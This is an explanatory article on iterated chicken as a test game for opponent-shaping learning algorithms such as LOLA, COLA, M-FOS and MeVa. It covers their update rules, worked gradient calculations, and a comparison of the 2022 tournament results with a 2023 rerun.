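# Iterated chicken as a test for agents that shape each other's learning

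## What is iterated chicken, and what makes it hard for learning agents?

Chicken is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is named after a dare in which two drivers race toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published a study of the game in 1966, and political scientists use it as a model of nuclear brinkmanship. Biologists call it the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource that only one can have, and each either escalates like a hawk or backs off like a dove.

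In iterated chicken, the same two players play chicken many times. Computer scientists use it as a small, exactly computable test for learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to raise their payoff. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) used it, along with the iterated prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, to test M-FOS, a method by which one agent learns to steer what another learns.

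### The payoffs

Lu and colleagues used the following numbers. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Go straight | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

The prisoner's dilemma looks similar to chicken. Two players each cooperate or defect. In the version that Lu and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, because it gives 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. So two self-interested players end up with −2 each, although both would prefer −1.

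Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* that the prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in the best response to an aggressive move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to defection is to defect, while in chicken, the best response to a player who goes straight is to swerve, for a payoff of -1 instead of -100. No move in chicken is therefore always best, and a driver who could convince the other that he will go straight would win.

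Matching pennies differs from both because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The players have nothing to cooperate about, and the only safe course is to be unpredictable. Chicken is partly like this. With the payoffs in the table, the three outcomes without a crash differ only in who gains at whose expense, and the drivers' only shared interest is avoiding the crash.

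### Stable outcomes in a single round

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its moves. Let p be one player's chance of going straight and q the other's. The first player gains 1 with probability p(1 − q), loses 1 with probability (1 − p)q and loses 100 with probability pq. These terms add up to an expected payoff of

p − q − 100pq.

As the first player raises p, this payoff changes at the rate 1 − 100q. Going straight is therefore better only if the other player goes straight less than 1% of the time. Above 1%, swerving is better, and at exactly 1% the two moves give the same expected payoff.

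The game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In two of them, one player always goes straight and the other always swerves. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each player independently goes straight with probability 1%, so they crash once in 10,000 rounds on average, and each has an expected payoff of −0.01 per round. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 0 to +1 by going straight.

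The two players prefer different one-sided equilibria, and the rules favour neither. The players therefore face what game theorists call equilibrium selection, the problem of settling on one of several stable outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, does not pose this problem because it has only one equilibrium.

A player who always swerves gets 0 or −1, whatever the other player does. No other policy guarantees at least −1, because a player who goes straight with probability p against someone who always goes straight expects −1 − 99p. The player who swerves at a one-sided equilibrium therefore gets only what she could have guaranteed herself. An agent that averages less than −1 would have done better by always swerving.

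### What a total score can show

The two players' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, when they sum to −200. The pair's expected total payoff is therefore −200 times the probability of a crash. Two drivers who always swerve, two who take turns, and a pair in which one always drives straight while the other always swerves all have a total of zero. In the prisoner's dilemma of Lu and colleagues, mutual cooperation has a strictly higher total than any other outcome, so a high joint score is evidence of cooperation. In their version of chicken, a high joint score is evidence only that the agents avoid crashes. The individual scores show which agent did better.

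This results from the chosen payoffs, not from chicken itself. Hutter's version gives each player 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. The pair therefore scores 60 by swerving together and only 40 when one yields, so their combined score rewards mutual swerving. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to play a third version in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Subtracting 2 from each of their payoffs gives 0, +1, −1 and −7, which is the matrix of Lu and colleagues with a much smaller penalty for crashing. The combined score is again the same whether both players swerve or only one does.

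| Version | Both swerve | One goes straight (that player, the other) | Crash | Chance of going straight at the mixed equilibrium | Payoff secured by swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −100, −100 | 1% | −1 |
| Hutter | 30, 30 | 40, 0 | −30, −30 | 25% | 0 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 | about 14% | 1 |

### Two kinds of repetition

"Iterated" can mean two things here. Players may meet for many rounds within one episode while their policies stay fixed. They may also play many episodes and update their policies after each one. Garcia Segura and colleagues use both kinds of iteration, with 20 rounds per episode and naive learners that update between episodes. Hutter's main experiments use only the second kind, with a single round between updates.

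When an episode has several rounds, a policy can respond to what happened in the previous one. In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) describe a policy as five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They weight each round at 0.96 of the one before, which makes an episode worth about 25 full rounds, and they attribute this set-up to Lu and colleagues. However, Lu and colleagues list the 0.96 discount factor for the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies but none for chicken, so their original chicken experiments may have had one round per episode.

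A strategy defined by five probabilities is enough for turn-taking. Each player swerves after winning a round and goes straight after yielding, and once they are alternating, both earn the same on average. Under Lu and colleagues' payoffs, alternating is as good as mutual swerving, but under Hutter's it earns each player an average of 20 per round, compared with 30 for mutual swerving.

A player can also use the same five numbers to threaten to go straight next time if the other player goes straight now. Conditional policies like this are the usual way to reach cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The best known is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation post about M-FOS, explains that if both players know which round is the last, the only equilibrium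 is to defect throughout, but players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation.

In chicken, the threat of punishment can keep both players swerving in early rounds even when the number of rounds is fixed. Take two rounds with Hutter's payoffs, and suppose that both players swerve in the first round and follow the mixed equilibrium in the second, where each expects 22.5. If one player goes straight in the first round, that player has to swerve in the second while the other goes straight, and gets 0. Going straight early therefore gains 10 and then loses 22.5. The threat is credible because the punishment is also an equilibrium of the last round. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players have no other equilibrium to use as a punishment in the last round.

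Retaliating against a persistent defector in the prisoner's dilemma improves a player's own payoff, from −3 to −2, whereas answering going straight with going straight in the chicken of Lu and colleagues lowers it from −1 to −100. Even if one such crash frightened the other driver into yielding forever after, the gain would not make up for the loss. Each later round would be worth 2 points more, which adds up to 48 points with a discount factor of 0.96, but the crash would lose 99 points compared with yielding. With Hutter's payoffs, a crash is only 30 points worse than yielding, and a single later victory, worth 40, nearly always makes up for it. Whether it makes sense to carry out a threat therefore depends on how bad the crash is. A threat may work against a learning agent however bad the crash is, because such an agent adapts to whatever policy it meets.

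### One step of naive learning

The simplest such agent is the naive learner. It computes how its own payoff would change if it altered its policy slightly, treats the other player as fixed, and moves its policy in the direction of improvement:

new policy parameters = old parameters + learning rate × slope of own payoff.

Learning is hard here because the other player is learning too. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that the slope describes what happens when one player changes and all else stays equal, but both players change at once.

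Lu and colleagues let their agents learn for 100 steps from random starting policies, with a learning rate of 1 in chicken. The parameters are log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which keep every probability between 0 and 1. Measured in log-odds, the slope of the one-round payoff is

p(1 − p)(1 − 100q).

If both players start by going straight half the time, the slope for each is 0.25 × (1 − 50) = −12.25. One step lowers each player's log-odds of going straight from 0 to −12.25, which cuts the probability from 0.5 to about 0.000005.

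Both players stay there. Either could gain almost a full point by going straight, since the other almost never does. But the factor p(1 − p) has also shrunk to 0.000005, so the next step is tiny, and at this learning rate it would take about 200,000 steps to climb back to the mixed equilibrium's 1%. The two naive learners have ended up at mutual swerving, which is not an equilibrium, because one large update left them with almost no gradient.

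This calculation simplifies the game to one round, and a policy with five probabilities can change in more ways. Still, the published scores for two naive learners are consistent with agents that quickly stop crashing. Lu and colleagues report −0.0 and Cooijmans and colleagues report −0.05, and an average of −0.05 for each player corresponds to one crash in 2,000 rounds. Any outcome without a crash averages zero across the pair, so we can't tell from either score whether both learners swerved or one won and the other lost.

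With a smaller crash penalty, the players do settle into opposite roles. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' version, the slope is p(1 − p)(1 − 7q), and going straight is the better choice as long as the other player does so less than one time in seven. If one player starts at 0.50 and the other at 0.45, again in a single round and with a learning rate of 1, both become more cautious at first, the second a little faster because it faces the bolder opponent. After seven steps they are at about 0.25 and 0.14. The second player is now below one in seven, so the first player's slope turns positive. The first then grows bolder, which pushes the second further down, until the first always goes straight and the second always yields.

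The mixed equilibrium lies on the border between these two outcomes. Two identical learners would approach it, but any difference between them, however small, grows and moves them away from it. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) note that gradient-based learners cannot reasonably be expected to find unstable equilibria of this kind.

In experiments, Hutter found that when two naive learners play each other, one learns to always go straight and the other to always swerve. Small differences in their starting parameters determine which one goes straight. Their payoffs then average 20 each, less than the 30 each would get if both swerved. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model against each other ten times, and every run ended with one model yielding. In each run, one model got about 3 and the other about 1. Across runs, each player's payoff averaged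 2.00, the same as if both had swerved.

A control experiment in the same study shows how much the players' initial behavior matters. The researchers gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes so far in the episode, and this player won the better share in 80% of runs. They then changed only the letters that stood for the opponent's two moves, which happened to make the opponent bolder at the start. With that change, the better-informed player yielded in every run.

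## How does an agent shape its opponent's learning in chicken?

A naive learner adjusts to its opponent's policy by a known formula. An opponent who knows the formula can predict the learner's next step and choose a policy that makes that step favourable to itself. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first learning method built on this idea.

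### The LOLA update

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × slope of V₂ in θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take next, and η is the opponent's assumed learning rate. The slope is in the opponent's own parameters, because those are the only ones the opponent can change. (Equation 1 in Lu and colleagues has the shaper's parameters in that place, which is a misprint.)

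The predicted step depends on θ₁ because what the opponent learns depends on the policy it faces. The LOLA agent's slope therefore has two parts. The direct part measures how its payoff changes with its own policy while the opponent's predicted policy is held fixed. The shaping part measures how its payoff changes because its policy affects what the opponent learns.

In the earlier one-round game, where both players go straight half the time and have learning rates of 1, the naive slope is −12.25 for each player. A LOLA agent therefore predicts that its opponent's log-odds of going straight will fall from 0 to −12.25, a probability of about 0.000005. Against such an opponent, the direct part of the slope is 0.25 × (1 − 100 × 0.000005), almost exactly 0.25. The shaping part adds less than 0.002, because the opponent is already so likely to swerve that the agent can hardly influence it further,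 so the total is about +0.25. A naive learner in this position becomes much less likely to go straight, while a LOLA agent becomes more likely to, almost entirely because it expects its opponent to swerve.

Foerster and colleagues approximated the payoff after the opponent's step instead of calculating it exactly. They used a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the current slope in a straight line. This is accurate for small steps, but the step here is very large. At the start, the agent gains 12.75 points per unit fall in the opponent's log-odds, so the approximation gives a gain of about 156 points for a fall of 12.25 units. The actual gain is 25.5 points, because the payoff rises only from −25 to +0.5.

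The approximation also inflates the shaping part. If the agent raises its log-odds of going straight by one unit, the opponent's predicted step shifts 6.25 units toward swerving. Each of those units is worth 12.75 points to the agent, so the shaping part is about 79.7. Adding the agent's own slope of −12.25 gives roughly +67. A single update then takes the agent from even odds to about a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of swerving.

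If both players are LOLA agents of this kind, both make that jump, and they crash in practically every round. They stay stuck there because of the same factor, p(1 − p), that kept two naive learners stuck at mutual swerving. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that after one update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability, and it seems to keep doing so whatever the opponent does.

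The exact form moves in the same direction more slowly. Two identical agents each reach about 87% after ten updates. At every update, each agent expects the other to drop to almost zero, but the other becomes bolder instead.

### "Arrogant" agents

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues described such behaviour as "arrogant" in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018). An arrogant agent pushes ahead because it assumes its opponent will adapt, and it does not allow for an opponent doing the same. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways and apply forces x and y. Each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves coherently only if one of them pedals backwards. The first rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, and the second's is (x + y)² − 2y.

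The stable points of this game are those where x + y = 1. If the riders share the force equally there, each has a loss of 0. Two LOLA riders move away from these points, and with a learning rate of 0.1 they settle where x + y = 4/3. If they share the force equally there, each has a loss of about 0.44. Each has pushed harder to make the other ease off, but neither has. Letcher and colleagues prove that LOLA can only converge to outcomes that are worse for both riders, whatever the learning rate.

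Letcher and colleagues trace the failure to the shaping part of the update. This part treats the opponent's next step as a response to the agent's new policy, but an opponent that updates at the same time has seen only the old one. An older method, LookAhead, removes the shaping part by predicting the opponent's step and treating it as fixed. LookAhead preserves the stable points, but its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore proposed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which weakens the shaping part when it opposes LookAhead's direction or when the slopes are small, as they are near a stable point.

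Neither safeguard helps at the even start in chicken, because the shaping part points the same way as the straight-line version of LookAhead, which already gives a slope of about +64, and the naive slopes are far from small. SOS applies shaping at full strength, so its first step is identical to LOLA's. That step is about +144 because Letcher and colleagues keep a term that the original LOLA rule drops. This does not contradict their convergence proofs, which cover only sufficiently small learning rates and starting points near a stable point.

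Drivers in chicken can lose 100 points a round by being arrogant, much more than the tandem riders lose. Hutter likewise found that opponent-aware learning in chicken can end in the worst outcome for both agents when each tries to push the other towards the equilibrium it prefers.

Lu and colleagues list further limits of LOLA in their slides on M-FOS. It is myopic, because it shapes only the opponent's next learning step. It is inconsistent, because it assumes a naive opponent even when it plays a copy of itself. It is also unstable, because it relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from sampled play. LOLA also needs to know the opponent's payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the need to know the opponent's policy by estimating it from observed moves, but the agent still has to assume how that policy will change.

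### Consistent predictions: COLA

An obvious repair is to let the agent assume that its opponent uses LOLA too. The opponent might then be assuming the same, which calls for a third level, and so on. Willi and colleagues call this series higher-order LOLA and show that it does not always settle down. Their own method, COLA, skips the series and looks directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly:

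step₁ = α × slope in θ₁ of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + step₂),

with the mirror-image equation for the second player. Here α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that each player attributes to the other. Two neural networks propose the steps, and training reduces the gap between the two sides of each equation over a wide range of policies.

Willi and colleagues tested COLA in chicken using Lu and colleagues' payoffs. At a high look-ahead rate, SOS and the linear approximation of LOLA crashed, but COLA, higher-order LOLA and exact LOLA swerved. Competitive Gradient Descent, which solves a simplified local version of the game at each step, also swerved.

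Consistency does not seem to explain the good outcomes. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, COLA, Competitive Gradient Descent and fourth-order LOLA all swerved, although their consistency errors were 0.03, 2,330 and 4,320 respectively. Swerving does not require shaping either, because Competitive Gradient Descent does no shaping, as Willi and colleagues prove in the same paper. COLA's error was largest at a moderate look-ahead rate of 0.1, where it reached 0.70, compared with 0.01 at a rate of 1.

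The result for exact LOLA is also hard to reconcile with the worked example, where the exact rule pushes both agents towards going straight. Lowering the look-ahead rate to 0.5 does not reverse this, but at that rate two agents who start out going straight only 10% of the time do move towards swerving. Willi and colleagues drew their starting log-odds at random with a standard deviation of 1, however, and few such starts are that cautious. They note that chicken is the only game where they found the exact and straight-line forms behaving differently, but they do not explain why.

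Consistency does not always prevent arrogance either. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, Willi and colleagues found a perfectly consistent pair of rules that moves the riders away from every stable point. Letcher and colleagues had suspected that LOLA's arrogance came from its false model of its opponent, but two agents can evidently model each other accurately and still both push.

### M-FOS: learning to shape by trial and error

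Lu and colleagues dropped the prediction formula altogether. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in its own right, the meta-game, and learns to play it from experience. In chicken, one play of the meta-game runs as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. A neural network reads the two current policies, which together are the meta-state.
3. The network chooses the policy that the M-FOS player will use next. This choice is the meta-action.
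4. The two players play the inner game, chicken itself, and the M-FOS player's payoff from it is the reward.
5. The opponent takes its own learning step, in response to the policy it has just faced.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the opponent has had 100 learning steps, which completes one meta-episode. M-FOS then adjusts its network to raise the total reward over the meta-episode, and a new one begins with a fresh opponent.

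The total includes losses and gains that LOLA leaves out. Suppose that a naive learner currently goes straight 10% of the time. Swerving against it loses 0.1 points on average, and always going straight loses 9.1. But one step of learning against a driver who always goes straight cuts the learner's 10% to about 0.0015%, after which going straight earns nearly a full point per game. The shaper recovers the extra 9 points within nine more games. An agent that maximises its immediate payoff would not accept the initial loss. LOLA would, but for a poor reason. It calculates only the payoff after the opponent's predicted step, which excludes the crashes that teach the opponent to yield. M-FOS counts both those crashes and the later games that have to make up for them.

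Lu and colleagues trained the network, which has a single hidden layer of 256 units, separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a genetic algorithm. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes choices more likely if they led to better results than expected, and limits how far the network can change at once. The genetic algorithm tries out 2,048 networks, keeps the best one and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of it. Neither method requires a derivative of the opponent's learning rule. For each match-up, Lu and colleagues report the better of the two results.

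M-FOS is called "model-free" because it lacks this formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results in AI, draws the same contrast between LOLA, which has an explicit model of its opponent, and M-FOS, which has none. M-FOS still needs more information than the term may suggest. In the matrix games, its network receives the opponent's exact policy at every step. It also has to train against a great many opponents as they learn from scratch, which involves crashes. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks how such a method could be trained where failed episodes are deadly, as in autonomous driving.

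In larger games, where a policy has too many parameters to read or write directly, M-FOS takes a record of recent play as input and outputs a signal that adjusts its inner policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues keep the two timescales in their work with language models, where the shaper updates only after the naive model has updated several times.

The amount of experience an agent needs to learn to shape its opponent may grow quickly with the size of the game. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified M-FOS that divides the continuous range of policies into a finite grid. The experience its proof requires for a near-optimal result on this grid grows exponentially with the number of states and moves in the inner game. The paper's experiments in matching pennies showed the same pattern. One-round chicken is about as small as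 a game can be, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work in larger games.

### Training M-FOS against itself

When two M-FOS agents play each other, neither has to model the other's model of it, because each learns only from its own rewards. But the starting point can then determine which equilibrium they reach in the meta-game, as it can for naive learners in the inner game.

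Lu and colleagues therefore control the starting point. With probability λ, an M-FOS agent in training plays a naive learner, and otherwise it plays another M-FOS agent. At first λ is 1, so the agents learn a good response to naive learners. λ then falls to 0, slowly enough for the agents to keep playing near their best against the current mix of opponents. The idea comes partly from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure, in which players begin with a shared expectation of how a rational player would act and adjust to each other from there.

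In chicken, this schedule rewards aggression at first, because a naive learner soon yields, but not for long. An agent that always goes straight earns 1 against a naive learner that has learned to yield and −100 against an M-FOS agent that also always goes straight. Always swerving would earn 0 and −1 against the same opponents. Going straight is therefore better only while λ is above 99%, when fewer than one match in a hundred is against another M-FOS agent. Once λ falls below that, an agent has to give way in at least some matches or learn to tell its opponents apart. The schedule does not specify which of two M-FOS agents should yield.

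### M-MAML and MeVa

Two other methods also account for many learning steps but give the agent less freedom than M-FOS does. One is M-MAML, which Lu and colleagues built as a comparison. It learns only a starting policy, chosen to maximize total payoff over the whole course of learning, assuming both players update naively from then on.

In chicken, a starting policy can be a powerful commitment because an agent that is almost certain to go straight learns slowly. If an agent starts by going straight 99% of the time against an opponent that does so 50% of the time, the agent's slope is only about −0.5, because p(1 − p) is small when p, its probability of going straight, is close to 1. The opponent's slope is −24.5. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the agent still goes straight 98% of the time and the opponent almost never does, so the agent wins.

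Cooijmans and colleagues proposed MeVa, short for Meta-Value Learning. A neural network learns to estimate the long-run value of a pair of policies, which is the discounted sum of the payoffs that the agent will collect as both players go on learning:

long-run value now = payoff now + γ × long-run value after the next learning step.

The discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. MeVa updates like a naive learner, but follows the gradient of this long-run value instead of the current payoff. When both players use MeVa, each player's estimate accounts for the other's use of it, which avoids LOLA's false assumption. Like M-FOS in the matrix games, MeVa requires access to the opponent's parameters.

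MeVa changes its policy by gradient steps, whereas M-FOS can swerve in one game and go straight with certainty in the next. Cooijmans and colleagues observe that M-FOS uses these sudden changes to disrupt the learning of naive and LOLA opponents. They argue that M-FOS has learned how to act against learners more than how to learn.

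## What did shaping agents learn in the 2022 tournament, and did the results hold up?

Lu and colleagues matched M-FOS, the naive learner, LOLA and M-MAML against each other and against themselves. Both players in a match learned for 100 steps. All methods started with random policies except M-MAML, which learns its starting policy. About two-thirds of the random starting probabilities lay between 27% and 73%.

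The researchers ran each experiment ten times with batches of 4,096 and calculated expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves. M-FOS trained against every opponent it was scored against, so its scores show how well it can learn to handle a familiar method but are weak evidence of how it would play against an unfamiliar opponent.

Each column of the table gives one method's average payoff per round against the opponent named at the start of the row.

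| Opponent | M-FOS's score | Naive learner's score | LOLA's score | M-MAML's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against M-FOS | −0.01 | −1.03 | 0.87 | −1.08 |
| Against naive learner | 0.97 | −0.0 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Against LOLA | −0.94 | −0.97 | −85.96 | −0.42 |
| Against M-MAML | 0.86 | −0.27 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

M-FOS scored 0.97 against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 1. The naive learner scored −1.03, slightly less than the −1 it could have secured by always swerving. The two scores sum to −0.06, which corresponds to about one crash in 3,300 rounds.

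This win probably took little skill. A naive learner that starts with even odds of swerving or going straight will swerve almost every time after its first learning step. An agent can then earn a point per round just by going straight. LOLA earned nearly as much against the naive learner (0.94).

When LOLA played itself, each side averaged −85.96, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Yet LOLA did better than any other method when self-play is excluded. It averaged 0.74 over its three other match-ups, compared with 0.30 for M-FOS, which lost only to LOLA.

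In the other two games, M-FOS lost to no opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored −0.51 against the naive learner, which scored −2.14, and −0.73 against LOLA, which scored −2.09. Both M-FOS scores were better than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, it won about 0.2 points per round against every other method, while all the match-ups without M-FOS ended within 0.02 of a draw.

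### Why the opening matters against LOLA

M-FOS normally starts with a random policy, and LOLA makes its first update in response to that policy. If M-FOS starts out about equally likely to swerve or go straight, LOLA switches to going straight and keeps doing so even after a crash. M-FOS then gets −1 if it swerves and −100 if it goes straight, so it swerves.

Lu and colleagues also tried letting M-FOS learn its first policy. The result reversed, with M-FOS at 0.5 and LOLA at −1.5.

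A bold opening works against LOLA for much the same reason that it helps M-MAML beat a naive learner. If M-FOS opens by going straight 99% of the time and LOLA starts at even odds, LOLA can gain almost nothing by pressuring M-FOS. In the linearized version of LOLA, the shaping term in the gradient drops from about 80 to about 0.1. The ordinary gradient then outweighs it, so LOLA's next update makes it almost certain to swerve. A random policy almost never starts out bold enough to have this effect.

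After rounding, the two published scores match a simple course of play in which M-FOS always goes straight, while LOLA goes straight half the time in the first round and swerves in the other 99. M-FOS's expected payoff is −49.5 in the first round and a total of 99 in the rest, an average of 0.495 per round. LOLA's average is −1.495. This is a reconstruction, because Lu and colleagues do not describe the opening that M-FOS learned.

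If this is right, M-FOS wins by risking a crash at the start, before LOLA has learned anything. The pair then crashes once in 200 rounds on average, compared with once in about 2,900 when M-FOS starts at random and yields.

The other scores seem to exclude the opening round, in which two random policies meet. Two random policies crash a quarter of the time on average, which would lower each player's 100-step average by 0.25, yet two naive learners scored −0.0. If so, the 0.5 includes the loss from an opening round that the −0.94 excludes, and choosing the first policy is worth even more than the two scores indicate.

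### The 2023 rerun

Cooijmans and colleagues repeated the three games and added MeVa to the tournament. Their M-FOS scores differed from the published ones, so they trained 30 M-FOS models with the original code and settings and played 4,096 matches with each. The next table compares the chicken scores from the two studies.

| Match-up | Lu and colleagues | Cooijmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
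| M-FOS, naive learner | 0.97, −1.03 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.94, 0.87 | −1.16, 0.79 |
| M-FOS against itself | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| LOLA, naive learner | 0.94, −0.97 | 0.38, −0.40 |
| LOLA against itself | −85.96 | −1.64 |
| M-MAML, naive learner | 0.27, −0.27 | 0.98, −0.99 |
| M-MAML, LOLA | −0.42, 0.40 | 0.78, −0.80 |
| M-MAML against itself | −0.15 | −0.45 |

The M-FOS results in chicken held up. M-FOS again beat the naive learner, with exactly the same scores, and again lost to LOLA. It scored −1.16 against LOLA, which is worse than always swerving, but the standard error is 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance.

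The rerun casts doubt on M-FOS's published win over LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, because this time each scored −1.02. The original paper's appendix may explain the difference. The published win came from M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm, whereas M-FOS trained with PPO had drawn with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. In chicken, M-FOS scored −0.94 against LOLA and 0.97 against the naive learner with either training method, so those results don't depend on choosing the better one.

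LOLA crashed against itself far less often in the rerun, where its score of −1.64 corresponds to a crash in 1.6% of rounds. The most likely explanation is the learning rate, although Cooijmans and colleagues do not suggest this. They average payoffs over an episode, whereas the earlier work adds them up, and they calculate that the learning rate must be 25 times larger to have the same effect. They used 25 in the other two games (2.5 for some methods in matching pennies), but only 1 in chicken because of its large payoffs. By that conversion, their LOLA learned at 1/25 of the original rate, and a slower LOLA is less likely to switch to going straight in a single update. That would also explain why it won so much less from the naive learner.

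The M-FOS matches ran on the original code, presumably with LOLA at its original rate. So the rerun probably used a fast LOLA against M-FOS, which lost to it, and a slow LOLA against everyone else. Because the rerun did not recreate the original conditions of the experiment that gave −85.96, it does not refute that result. Willi and colleagues also saw the straight-line form of LOLA crash with the same payoffs, though two of them also co-wrote the M-FOS paper.

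MeVa beat the naive learner by 0.96 to −0.98 and averaged −0.08 against itself, which is one crash in 1,250 rounds. It lost to LOLA by only −0.23 to 0.14, but this was the slow LOLA, so the score does not show that MeVa does better against LOLA than M-FOS does. Cooijmans and colleagues did not test MeVa against M-FOS because they saw no clearly fair way to train the two together.

### The objection to the M-MAML scores

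Cooijmans and colleagues call the original M-MAML results "meaningless" because, they say, Lu's team trained M-MAML as the first player and then also used it as the second.

This is a serious mistake in matching pennies because a starting policy that is good for the player who wants the coins to match is equally bad for the player who wants them to differ. The scores are consistent with this. M-MAML won only 0.01 per round from the naive learner in the original tournament, but 0.10 in the rerun, where each role had its own trained version.

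Chicken is symmetric, so a starting policy that is good for one player is also good for the other. If the policy depends on the previous round, this holds only when each player reads that round from its own side, so that "I swerved and you went straight" refers to its own swerve. Under that condition, the argument is no reason to discard the chicken scores.

Even so, M-MAML's chicken scores changed a great deal in the rerun. Its modest win over the naive learner became near-total, and it beat LOLA instead of losing to it. The cause is unclear because the rerun used both a new implementation of M-MAML and a slower LOLA. The new scores do strengthen the case that the opening matters, because M-MAML chooses only its starting policy. M-FOS's score of 0.86 against M-MAML has no usable replacement, since Cooijmans and colleagues left that match-up out of their tables.

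### One round or many?

The two studies may not have used the same game. Cooijmans and colleagues had their agents play chicken over many discounted rounds, but the original study may have used only one round per episode. Lu and colleagues list no discount factor for chicken, and they call it simply a matrix game while describing the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies as "iterated".

A detail in the COLA paper suggests that chicken was played for a single round. Willi and colleagues plot the learning steps in chicken as arrows on a flat plane, which works if each player has one number to learn. They do the same for matching pennies, which they describe as a single-shot game, but not for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. This is only indirect evidence about the tournament, and the published descriptions do not resolve the discrepancy.

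In the comparison of learning rates, the factor of 25 applies only if the original chicken added up payoffs over many discounted rounds. If it had one round, both studies used a rate of 1 on the same scale. Even then, the rerun's LOLA would have learned more slowly, because it spread its learning over five probabilities and the first round counted for only 4% of the payoff.

Having one round per episode also limits what the original agents could have learned, because each policy is then a single probability of going straight. Two agents with such policies cannot take turns or punish each other within an episode. Only M-FOS, which takes both policies as input before choosing its next one, could do either from one episode to the next.

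### What two M-FOS agents do to each other

Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in both studies, so they almost never crash. This is a large improvement on LOLA, but it doesn't show that both agents swerve. The average would also be near zero if one agent always yielded and each was equally likely to be the one that Lu and colleagues scored. The mixed equilibrium also has an expected payoff of exactly −0.01.

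Cooijmans and colleagues report how much scores varied in the rerun, which gives a clue to what the agents learned. For M-FOS against itself, the standard error across 30 models is 0.13, so the standard deviation between models is about 0.7 (0.13 × √30). That is very large when payoffs without a crash lie between −1 and +1. If every pair had learned mutual swerving or the mixed equilibrium, all the models would have averaged about zero.

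The spread would be 0.7 if half the models averaged zero and the rest split evenly between +1 and −1, or if one agent in every pair won 85% of rounds. Crashes could also add to the spread, but frequent crashes would tend to pull the overall average well below zero. The most natural reading is that in many training runs, one M-FOS agent learned to go straight and the other learned to yield.

The roles also seem to be set during training. If the random starting policies decided who won each match, the wins and losses would cancel out over a model's 4,096 matches, and the models would differ by only about 0.02. The standard error for M-FOS against itself was 0.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.01 in matching pennies. Chicken was the only one of the three games in which the payoff was divided very differently when the same method was trained again.

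This complicates a claim by the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose article says that M-FOS "achieves perfect cooperation in self-play" and infers that a world full of such agents would be maximally pro-social. The article discusses the prisoner's dilemma, where the scores support the claim. In chicken, the same training also brings the combined payoff close to its maximum, but apparently often with one agent winning and the other losing. The article leaves open whether two M-FOS agents could settle on bad equilibria.

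### A 2026 tournament with cheaper crashes

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, retrained M-FOS for a new tournament after checking that their version could reproduce earlier results. In their chicken game, both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. A crash is therefore only 1 point worse than swerving alone, compared with 99 points worse in the original game. Each match lasted 20 rounds, and the agents could learn over 50 matches.

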